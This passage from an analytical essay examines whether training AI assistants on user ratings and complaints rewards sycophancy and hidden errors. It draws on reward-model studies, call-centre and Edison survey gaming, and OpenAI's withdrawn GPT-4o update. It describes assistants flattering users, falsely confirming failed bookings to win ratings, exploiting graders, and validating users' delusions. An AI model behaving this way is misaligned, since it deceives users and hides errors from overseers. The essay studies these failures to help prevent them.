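To find out how often this happens, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection made the system more sycophantic as n grew, while on the questions where correction scored higher, it made the system less sycophantic. The premise that optimization favours whatever lowers complaints therefore doesn't establish that errors will increase, because quite often a correct answer is what lowers complaints.

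Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that agreement is rewarded most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, they would be a worse signal in this respect than the judgements of independent paid raters.

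The evidence that preference training makes models more sycophantic is less settled than the theory. Researchers often measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the mixed findings are partly an artefact of this measure, which combines how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training changes mostly the firmness. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training strengthened resistance to it.

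### Objections to the premise about optimization

The strongest argument for mild optimization comes from Gao and colleagues' curves. The true score rises at first, so a company that makes small changes and stops early should come out ahead. They found that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, add that over-optimizing is not always harmful, and that its effect depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. Over-optimizing is merely useless when very large gaps are extremely rare (the weak form of Goodhart's law), but can be harmful when the gap has a long tail (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) summarizes the earlier proofs as showing that the outcome depends on how thick the tail of the gap is compared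 with the tail of the goal.

Relying on gentle training has three problems. First, the company needs to know when to stop, and Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold score. A company that watches complaints sees the equivalent of the proxy score, which was still improving after the gold score began to fall. Second, in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a small β moves the system only a little, but it still moves it towards agreement if the ratings favour agreement. Third, small steps add up when a company retrains on data from live users every few hours, as Cursor does.

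Fresh ratings between steps would leave the model with the same mistaken picture if they came from customers who did not notice the failed booking. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy at each of k steps should improve the final gold score by b·d·log k, but their calculation takes the fresh labels from the gold standard. An assistant that confirms every booking has nearly the largest possible gap between how good it seems and how good it is, and a language model can easily behave this way. A company would therefore be unwise to assume that the distribution of its own gap has a short tail.

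Another objection is that complaints are the right kind of signal because they are negative. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training on raters' choices between two responses makes models sycophantic, because the comparisons capture agreement with the user but lose subtler qualities, and that more such data cannot fix this. It considers rules about what not to do a sounder basis for training. A complaint resembles such a rule because it marks something to avoid. But users complain about more than errors. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI* (2026) proposes that a single reward mixes dissatisfaction with wrong content and dissatisfaction with social discomfort. If so, a thumbs-down on a correct refusal has the same effect on the model as a thumbs-down on a false statement. The paper offers no experiment to support this, but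 the proposal fits the earlier example of complaints about correct answers. A company would get closer to the rules that *Via Negativa* recommends if it asked users which kind of complaint they had.

### When hiding is easier than fixing

The third premise depends on what "easier" means. In Shapira and colleagues' idealized training, a behaviour spreads if it earns high ratings, and the more common it is at the start, the less optimization pressure it needs to spread. An invented example applies their formula to an assistant whose booking tool has failed. At first the assistant manages to book another way in 1% of cases, falsely reports success in 10% and admits failure in 89%. Customers give a rating of 1 if they believe the booking went through and 0 if they are told it failed. In the lower half of the table, customers check the booking before they rate, and a false report earns −1.

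| | Start | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers cannot check** | | | | |
| Books another way | 1% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Falsely reports success | 10% | 23% | 65% | 86% |
| Admits failure | 89% | 75% | 29% | 5% |
| **Customers check first** | | | | |
| Books another way | 1% | 3% | 18% | 62% |
| Falsely reports success | 10% | 4% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Admits failure | 89% | 93% | 81% | 37% |

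When customers cannot check whether a booking was made, a real booking and a false report of one look the same to them and get the same rating. The assistant started with ten false reports for every real rebooking, and stronger optimization does not change that ratio. As optimization increases, errors rise from 10% of cases to 86%, while complaints almost disappear.

A more capable assistant starts with a better ratio of real successes to false reports of success, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If it could book another way half the time and falsely reported success in 10% of cases, strong pressure would still raise false reports to about 17%, because it would falsely report success in some cases where it used to admit failure.

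The lower half of the table shows the objection in its strongest form. If users can check the result, the assistant gains nothing by hiding errors, and the same training on the same kind of ratings makes it both more honest and better at its job. Many tasks are like this. A programmer can run the code, and a customer can look for the ticket in the airline's app. Complaints would then be a good signal, and companies would be making a mistake to give them up.

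The strength of the objection depends on how many customers check before they rate. With these ratings, false reports score lower on average than honest admissions only if customers catch more than half of them before rating. That is plausible for a booking, if the company waits a day before asking for a rating. It is much less plausible for a refund due in ten days, or for tax advice whose faults appear at an audit. A few such tasks are enough to make the premise true, since the premise is only that hiding is easier in some tasks. But a company whose product only handles tasks like bookings can reasonably reply that the argument does not apply to it.

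### Whether other signals catch the hidden errors

One objection is that companies rarely train on ratings alone, so other signals can still penalize a false confirmation that satisfies the customer. If a program compares each confirmation with the booking system's record, the assistant gains nothing by lying. OpenAI's explanation that its withdrawn GPT-4o update weakened the influence of the main reward signal supports this objection, since it implies that the signal had been keeping sycophancy in check.

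The earlier example of weighted signals assumed a perfect accuracy check, but the same calculation works for an imperfect one. If the check catches a share c of false confirmations and passes the rest as accurate, training favours false confirmations once the weight on user ratings exceeds c/(c + 0.7), where 0.7 is the gap between the user's ratings of the two replies. With a perfect check the limit is 0.59, as before. It drops to 0.42 if the check catches half of the false confirmations, and to 0.22 if it catches a fifth. A mediocre check is still useful if the company keeps the weight on ratings low. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about hard-to-measure tasks supports the same conclusion.

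Some checks are harder to build than the booking example suggests. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty applied whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief. The correction depends on reliably detecting such agreement, but they warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

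As another remedy, Lang and colleagues gave the training process exact information about what the rater could not see and what the rater would assume. In four small simulations, the usual method never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it three times, though they judged one of those successes to be luck. The correction failed in the case from the installation table, with even odds of success and an evenly divided rater, where the assistant kept suppressing its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so ratings cannot show how much users mind the suppression, however many are collected.

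Even so, this is the weakest of the four premises. Ratings will always depend on what users see, and hiding errors will be easier than fixing them in at least some tasks, but whether anything else catches the hidden errors depends on the company's choices. For bookings, refunds and payments, the company already has a record of what happened and can easily check the assistant's claims against it. The premise is most plausible for advice, where the company often has no such record.

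## What happens when people are judged on satisfaction scores

Employers scored their staff on customer satisfaction long before anyone trained an AI model on it, and staff often found ways to raise their scores without improving the service. Evidence also comes from universities that assign students to teachers at random, which lets researchers compare a teacher's ratings with how well the students did later.

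### How call centres measure their agents

Call centres usually judge their agents on several measures. *Average handling time* is the average time an agent spends on a call. It matters because staff often account for 70% or more of a call centre's running costs, according to *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005). *Satisfaction scores* come from surveying some callers afterwards. *First-contact resolution* is the share of problems an agent solves without the customer having to call again. Managers may also track complaints and the *deflection rate*, the share of contacts that never reach a human, though deflection depends more on the phone menu or chatbot than on the agent.

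Call-centre agents can improve any of their performance scores without helping customers more. Ending a difficult call early shortens handling time. Asking callers for a top score, or keeping unhappy callers out of the survey, raises the average satisfaction rating. If the centre relies on agents' own notes, marking an unsolved case as solved raises the first-contact resolution rate, and recording complaints as something else lowers the complaint count.

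Brown and colleagues analysed a year of calls to an Israeli bank's small call centre in 1999, including about 450,000 from customers who asked for an agent. From January to October, 7% of conversations with agents lasted less than ten seconds. The manager found that this was mainly because agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and the share was 2% in November and December.

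Hanging up also improves an agent's performance figures. Suppose an agent takes 100 calls that would last 200 seconds on average, and cuts off seven of them after five seconds. The average handling time drops to about 186 seconds, and the agent still gets credit for 100 calls. Brown and colleagues remark that agents often hang up on customers because of incentive schemes that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. They don't say whether this bank had such a scheme, so a target may not have caused the hang-ups here.

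The customers knew immediately that something had gone wrong, so this was not a hidden error like the false flight confirmation. But handling time and the number of calls handled don't depend on what the customer thinks. Averages also hide such calls, while a simple chart of calls by length shows them clearly.

### A company that earned money for satisfied customers

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, gamed a satisfaction survey on a much larger scale. From 1997 to 2003 its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), tied part of the company's income to a telephone survey by an independent firm, Maritz Research. Customers rated the service from 1 to 5, with "5+" as a sixth, higher score. Under the original terms, Edison earned $2 million a year if 68% of scores were a 5 or 5+, rising to $10 million at 72%. It faced equal penalties if that share was between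 60% and 56%.

The scheme began when Edison was short of planners, the staff who design electrical connections for new and remodelled buildings. About half of them retired in 1996, construction then boomed, and hiring and training replacements took years. CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes several quicker ways to raise the score.

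Planners controlled the customer phone numbers that went to Maritz. When they expected a bad rating, some left the number blank, typed letters in its place or scrambled the digits. Others entered their own mobile number, a relative's number or one from a list of customers they could rely on to give a 5+.

Planners also "sold the survey" to the customers who remained. They handed out flashlights, coffee cups and golf balls with slogans about 5+ satisfaction, and some told customers that anything below a 5 was a failing score. Edison's managers approved of the gifts and of asking for a 5+. One of Edison's expert witnesses testified that selling a survey is very common in the industry when pay depends on the results.

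Some of this coaching corrected a real flaw. A 4 meant that most of the customer's needs had been met, but it earned Edison no more than a 1 did. Nearly every planner the company interviewed thought customers did not understand this.

Meter readers could raise satisfaction scores without falsifying anything. They were supposed to press a button on a handheld device after any memorable encounter with a customer, good or bad. Maritz surveyed only the customers they marked this way, so they could keep unhappy customers out of the survey by not pressing the button. Edison conceded that it had no practical way to check that meter readers were recording the bad encounters too, and it offered to refund all the rewards that came from meter reading.

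Edison earned separate rewards for low injury rates, the part of the case closest to a complaint count. Recorded injuries fall when fewer people get hurt, but also when more injuries go unrecorded. Edison's own investigation found that it had undercounted first aid cases, and CPUC concluded that the company had submitted false and misleading safety data. Meanwhile, the regulator had used recent figures to lower its benchmark from 13.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. Any underreporting in those figures therefore became part of the standard against which CPUC judged later years.

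Two anonymous letters exposed the survey fraud. After the first, in March 2003, an internal review concluded that any problems were inadvertent. The second, that November, led Edison to bring in outside lawyers, who had interviewed about 258 employees by the following April. The company found deliberate misconduct by at least 36 people in the planners' department and thought there were probably more. CPUC found that the manipulation was pervasive and that some managers had encouraged it. CPUC (2008) put the total penalty at $146 million, which covered the satisfaction and safety data.

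### Whether the gaming raised Edison's scores

Edison accepted that staff had rigged the surveys but told regulators this had done little harm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Edison argues for lower fine*. Its experts had some good evidence. In a field test, one group of customers heard a script that mentioned the survey and the company's wish to provide 5+ service, a second group also heard that a score below 5 was a failure, and a control group heard neither. The scripts made no statistically significant difference, and most people who heard one could not remember it. Scores also did not drop noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after the selling and the falsification had stopped.

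Another of Edison's arguments is weaker, because a small sample does not reduce the bias from falsified records. Maritz interviewed only about 1.6% of the customers in its sample, so Edison correctly calculated that a planner would have to falsify 62 records, on average, to affect one interview. But suppose 65 out of every 100 customers would give a 5 or 5+, a rate that earns Edison nothing. If planners remove ten of the other 35, then 65 of the remaining 90 are satisfied, or 72%. If that happened in all four areas that the survey covered, Edison would earn the maximum $10 million, whether Maritz interviewed 1% of customers or all of them.

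Planners would have needed to falsify many records to do this, and the evidence that they did is inconclusive. Edison traced only nine interviews to employees' own phone numbers. But in 2002 it could not explain why Maritz had rejected 7,694 records as invalid, equal to about 9% of the orders that Edison sent Maritz that year. Nobody knows how many of these records were deliberately falsified or how many belonged to unhappy customers.

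CPUC rejected the company's statistics. It argued that scores had risen by 20% to 30% just after half of the experienced planners left, which only manipulation could explain. It also thought the new planners' growing experience had helped keep scores level after 2001. That experience might also explain why scores did not fall once the cheating stopped. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the survey was the main evidence of service quality. CPUC decided it could not rely on the survey data at all in granting rewards.

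### Student ratings and later grades

Teachers' quality can be measured without relying on ratings. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The Academy randomly assigned students to professors in its compulsory courses, and everyone in a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. In mathematics, the professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient marker could not raise only their own students' grades. Students also had to take later courses that build on introductory calculus, such as aeronautics, regardless of how well their first professor had taught them.

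Carrell and West could therefore separately estimate each calculus professor's effect on students' grades in calculus and in the later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation above average on either measure raised the corresponding grades by about 0.05 standard deviations, which in calculus was about 0.6% of the points in the course.

Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised calculus grades (rank correlation 0.36) and lower ratings to professors who raised grades in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings. The pattern held even for the question about how much students had learned.

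The correlations give a rough idea of what a university would lose if it chose professors by their ratings. If ratings and professors' effects on grades both follow bell curves, the best-rated of ten professors would raise calculus grades by about 0.03 standard deviations compared with an average professor, and lower later grades by about 0.02. The loss for each student is tiny, but a university that looked only at ratings and calculus exams would think it had chosen well.

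Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse later, perhaps because those professors taught more closely to the exam, which all the professors saw in advance. Students disappointed with their calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards, which would make later grades a poor measure of the teaching. The negative link between ratings and later achievement may also be specific to calculus. In a 2008 version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West described ratings only as "poor predictors" of later achievement.

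Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari's *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (2011) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, among students who entered in 1998. Teachers received worse ratings if their students did better later, and better ratings if their students got high grades in the teachers' own course. Bocconi assigned these students at random to a class for each compulsory course, with the same syllabus and exam questions in every class. Students of the most effective teacher later scored about 23% of a standard deviation higher than students of the least effective, which corresponds to about 1.4% of the average starting wage. Another 2011 version of the paper put the gap at about 43%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unlike the Air Force mathematicians, Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' exams, so generous marking may partly explain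 the pattern.

### When a rating tracks quality

Braga and colleagues explain their result by assuming that students rate how satisfied they are, which depends on their grades and learning minus the burden of the effort. Good teachers demand more effort, which is a greater burden for weaker students. Suppose a demanding teacher gives every student 2 points more in grades and learning but makes them all work harder. If the extra work is a burden of 1 point for a strong student, that student will rate this teacher above an easier one. If it is a burden of 3 points for a weaker student, that student will rate this teacher below the easier one, despite the same gain in grades and learning.

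Two further findings fit this account. Ratings matched teachers' real effectiveness more closely in classes with more students who had scored highly on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire asked about the whole course, so the ratings must partly reflect how students felt when they filled it in.

Timing matters too. Bocconi's students rated their teachers towards the end of term, before they could know whether the course would help them later. Strong students could not know this either, but their ratings were still more accurate. In Braga and colleagues' model, this is because they find hard work less of a burden. The public radio station WUTC (2014), reporting on the research, suggested instead that the best students may see the benefit of being pushed. If that is right, a rater who knows the subject well can partly make up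 for having to rate early. For an AI assistant, the model implies that experts give more accurate ratings only when they don't mind the effort that a good answer requires, while the radio report implies that they should do so whenever they can judge the answer.

Edison's customers were better able than the students to judge the service they received. A homeowner can usually tell whether a planner was helpful and whether the electricity was connected on time, so an honest survey would probably have measured the service fairly. To inflate their scores, Edison's staff had to interfere with who answered the survey and what customers had heard about the scale. Professors could get high ratings for teaching that left students worse prepared without doing anything dishonest.

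### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Like students rating a professor, people rating a chatbot often do so too early, and some know too little about the subject to judge the advice. The teaching studies therefore support the argument's first premise, that ratings depend on what users perceive. They also show how selecting by ratings can go wrong even when nobody games them. A university that promotes its best-rated professors selects in much the same way as a company that A/B tests its assistant and keeps the best-rated version.

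The studies are much weaker evidence about the effects of training a system on ratings, because they compare professors who already taught differently, while training changes a model with every update. Carrell and West found that a professor's effect on grades hardly changed from one year to the next, which suggests that the ratings did little to change how anyone taught.

People also get few scores to learn from. Maritz completed 1,357 interviews about Edison's planners in 2002, when the company had about 200 planners, so each planner received about seven ratings, too few to learn much from by trial and error. The planners worked out some of their tricks by reasoning about the survey's rules and learned others from colleagues and managers. A model in training may have no information about how the ratings work, but it can receive many thousands of them. It may then learn a habit that raises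 ratings slightly and that no person would have thought of, and every copy of the model has that habit after the next update.

Norms restrained some of Edison's staff. Some planners felt uncomfortable about selling the survey, and at least one person risked writing to a senior vice president, although 62% of employees said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour. Edison could also punish people, and it fired one employee and suspended seven. A model's earlier training may give it something similar to norms, such as a tendency to admit mistakes. But training on ratings adjusts the same parameters that produce this tendency, so it can weaken the restraint while rewarding the behaviour the restraint should prevent.

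In other respects, people have more reason and opportunity to misbehave than models do. The bank's agents hung up because they wanted a rest, which a model does not need. Edison's planners could falsify records because they had access to the customer database, while a chat assistant normally cannot change which users a company surveys. The company's managers can, so the Edison case is a better guide to how people might handle an AI system's scores than to what the system itself would learn. But if the company let the assistant decide when to end a conversation or ask for a rating, the assistant would be in the same position as Edison's meter readers, and training on those ratings would reward it for asking only satisfied users.

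## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train this version, and had chosen it over others partly because users liked it. Within days, people were complaining publicly that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew the version.

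Almost everything known about the case comes from inside OpenAI, which published two accounts within a week of the withdrawal. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the flattery and on what caused it.

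### From the candidate versions to the rollback

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues did not understand why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT because they find it useful.

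For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried these on some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users liked the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, best and were more likely to return to it each day than to the others.

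Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with the new model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this with HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it praised users in over-the-top language. The test results were good, however, and OpenAI launched the model despite the unease of a few expert testers because of the positive signals from users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

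OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided to return to GG, the version released in late March. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

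OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Someone who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brave may well click thumbs-up, but the reply is an error because it harms that person's interests.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

*Offline evaluations* run a model on fixed sets of prompts and grade its answers, without live users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and HH did well on them. None of the tests used in the launch decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test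 in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking dangerous instructions. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, and the harm comes from the answer. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress.

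The A/B test had a different weakness because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also been used to train HH. If training has relied too heavily on what users like, the resulting fault will look like an improvement in a test that measures what users like.

The test may even have selected for flattery. If it compared five versions, users' liking for them followed a bell curve, and quality and flattery contributed equally and independently to that liking, then the best-liked version would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average candidate in both quality and flattery. These assumptions are invented, since OpenAI has not published the candidates' scores, but they show how an A/B test can pick a model that is both better and more sycophantic, and why that model can look good on every test of intelligence.

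The human testers came closest to catching the problem, though it is unclear how close. In OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion in the channel never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about the fault that later forced it to withdraw the model, and it overrode that warning because of usage figures.

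Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. But if expert testers always had the final say, their personal tastes could hold back many harmless updates because the tone felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it could not tell whether the testers' feeling in this case reflected their taste or a fault in the model.

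### What caused the flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The second account, on 2 May, was more technical. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including better use of user feedback, the new thumbs-based reward signal, memory (information that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases,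 though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose that before the update a measured reply earned 0.30 more reward than a flattering one. The thumbs signal reduces this difference by 0.15, and the memory and data changes reduce it by 0.10 each. With any two of the three changes, the measured reply still earns at least 0.05 more. With all three, the flattering reply earns 0.05 more, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI often tests training adjustments independently before combining them, and engineers who did so here would find that the measured reply earned more reward with each change. They would catch the problem only by testing the combined model for flattery, and OpenAI had no such test.

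Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account. They write that teams went through the ingredients of HH and found that "the culprit" was training that had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article does not attribute this finding to a named person or describe how the teams reached it.

An *ablation* could help decide between the two explanations. Engineers would remove one change from the recipe, train the model again, measure its flattery, and then repeat this for each of the other changes. They would have to test every change. In the invented example, removing any one of the changes would fix the model, so an engineer who removed only the thumbs signal would wrongly name it as the sole cause. OpenAI reported no ablation in either of its accounts. It also did not reveal what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

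It is well established that OpenAI added thumbs data to the reward, that the resulting model was markedly more sycophantic, and that users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI, which is best placed to judge, inferred in an early assessment that the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. That inference is reasonable, but how much the signal contributed is unknown.

The thumbs signal is probably not the whole explanation. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and one of those was GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI says the thumbs-based reward was new in April, so GPT-4o had become too flattering before then, perhaps because of paid raters' judgements or earlier A/B tests.

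Even this inference has a gap, because OpenAI mentioned in its first explanation that it generally uses thumbs feedback to shape its models. The company may have trained earlier versions on the ratings in another way, for example by picking well-liked conversations for the model to imitate. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings as a reward for the first time, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

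### Why public complaints caught what ratings missed

Users preferred HH in the A/B test, but after the launch they complained about it so loudly that OpenAI withdrew it within three days of completing the rollout. This could have happened without most users changing their minds. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand disliked the new version enough to complain in public, 500,000 people would have complained. In a test group of 100,000 users, the same share would be 100 people, whose thumbs-downs would barely change the average.

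People who post complaints also test the model, which raters seldom do. The person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew that it was a bad idea and wanted to see what ChatGPT would reply. A small test like this, with a known right answer, measures error much more directly than a satisfaction rating does. Someone with a real business plan doesn't know the right answer, so a reply that the plan has potential looks like good news.

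Public posts also let users compare the replies they received. One person who is told that a question was brilliant may believe it, but if thousands of people share screenshots of the same compliment, each of them can see that the praise has nothing to do with the question. This is probably part of why the outcry grew so quickly, though nobody has published a study of the posts. Users can't see each other's thumbs ratings, so only the company could have noticed the pattern there, and it was looking at averages.

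The contrast has limits. OpenAI did not publish the thumbs ratings for the days when HH was live, and they may have fallen too, since the company monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend. The public complaints also drew attention to the problem because the flattery was crude. A version that praised people a little less, or only when they seemed to want it, could have kept the same ratings without being widely mocked.

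The earliest warnings came in March 2025, a month before HH, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. These emails would not have appeared in a count of complaints, and they would have counted as successes in a satisfaction score.

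### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that the restored model had "more balanced" behaviour, and it was more balanced than HH. But OpenAI went back only as far as GG, because that version had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose, so it kept a model that its chief executive had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version left in service, as its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records, though it acknowledged that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does.

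Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how often such crises happened or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. They do show a kind of error that the person affected may be unable to notice, because the harm is that they believe the answer.

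OpenAI was not counting such errors. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It did closely track how often people came back, but that measure may have been misleading. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that treats every daily return as a sign of a useful product will count its worst-off users as successes.

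After OpenAI released its next default model in August 2025, its safety team examined a statistical sample of conversations, so its estimates did not depend on users complaining. The team estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

### GPT-5 and the demand for a warmer model

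OpenAI trained GPT-5, the new default model, directly against sycophancy. Graders scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for flattery and agreement, and OpenAI used the scores as a reward signal. In an offline test where lower is better, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

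If GPT-5 cut sycophancy by 69% to 75%, the restored GPT-4o, which people were using just before, was sycophantic three to four times as often. OpenAI gave no absolute rate, so the restored model may have been sycophantic often or only rarely. GPT-5 could also have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is a risk with any detector used in training. The measurement on live traffic offers some protection, because OpenAI sampled responses at random instead of waiting for users to flag them. That protection is weaker if the same grader scored both the training answers and the sample, and OpenAI did not say whether it did.

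Some users disliked the result because they found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. When it later announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had brought the model back after some paying subscribers asked for more time to move their work over and praised its conversational style and warmth. The company also used this feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

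Users who prefer warmth do not necessarily prefer errors, since an assistant can be friendly and still tell a user that the café will fail. But a request for a warmer model and a request for a more flattering one may look alike to the company in the ratings. Experiments can test whether users in general reward answers that harm them.

Commercial pressure pushed the same way. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told the Times that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever, and that he thought the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. This shows that six months after HH, OpenAI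 was still setting goals by a measure on which HH had done well, though it does not show that anyone weakened a safeguard.

### What OpenAI tests before a launch

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception, made-up facts and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance, which it had expected to be subtle.

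The later documents show some of this in practice. OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on a model's safety tests, with its larger releases, and the GPT-5 card contains the sycophancy scores. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added both to the baseline safety tests it runs before a release.

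OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults on 6 August 2026, describes tests in which an AI plays a difficult user over a long conversation and graders check every reply. The card has no separate section on sycophancy. Its mental health and emotional reliance tests cover some of the worst consequences of sycophancy, but they would not cover ordinary flattery about a business plan.

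That card describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had deliberately made hard, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying subscribers, violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the disparity.

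In both April 2025 and August 2026, a test before launch gave worrying results, but OpenAI relied on reassuring results from live use. In April 2025 the live results showed that people liked the model, whereas in August 2026 they measured how often the model gave bad answers. The August 2026 measurement is much better evidence about errors, provided that the experiment was large enough to detect rare ones, but the card does not give its size.

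The card also includes a set of past conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI runs the new model on them, and an AI grader with web access checks the facts. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on this set than the previous default model. The model gains nothing by pleasing the person who complained, because the grader checks only whether its answers are accurate, but the set contains only the kinds of mistakes that users notice.

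### The lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

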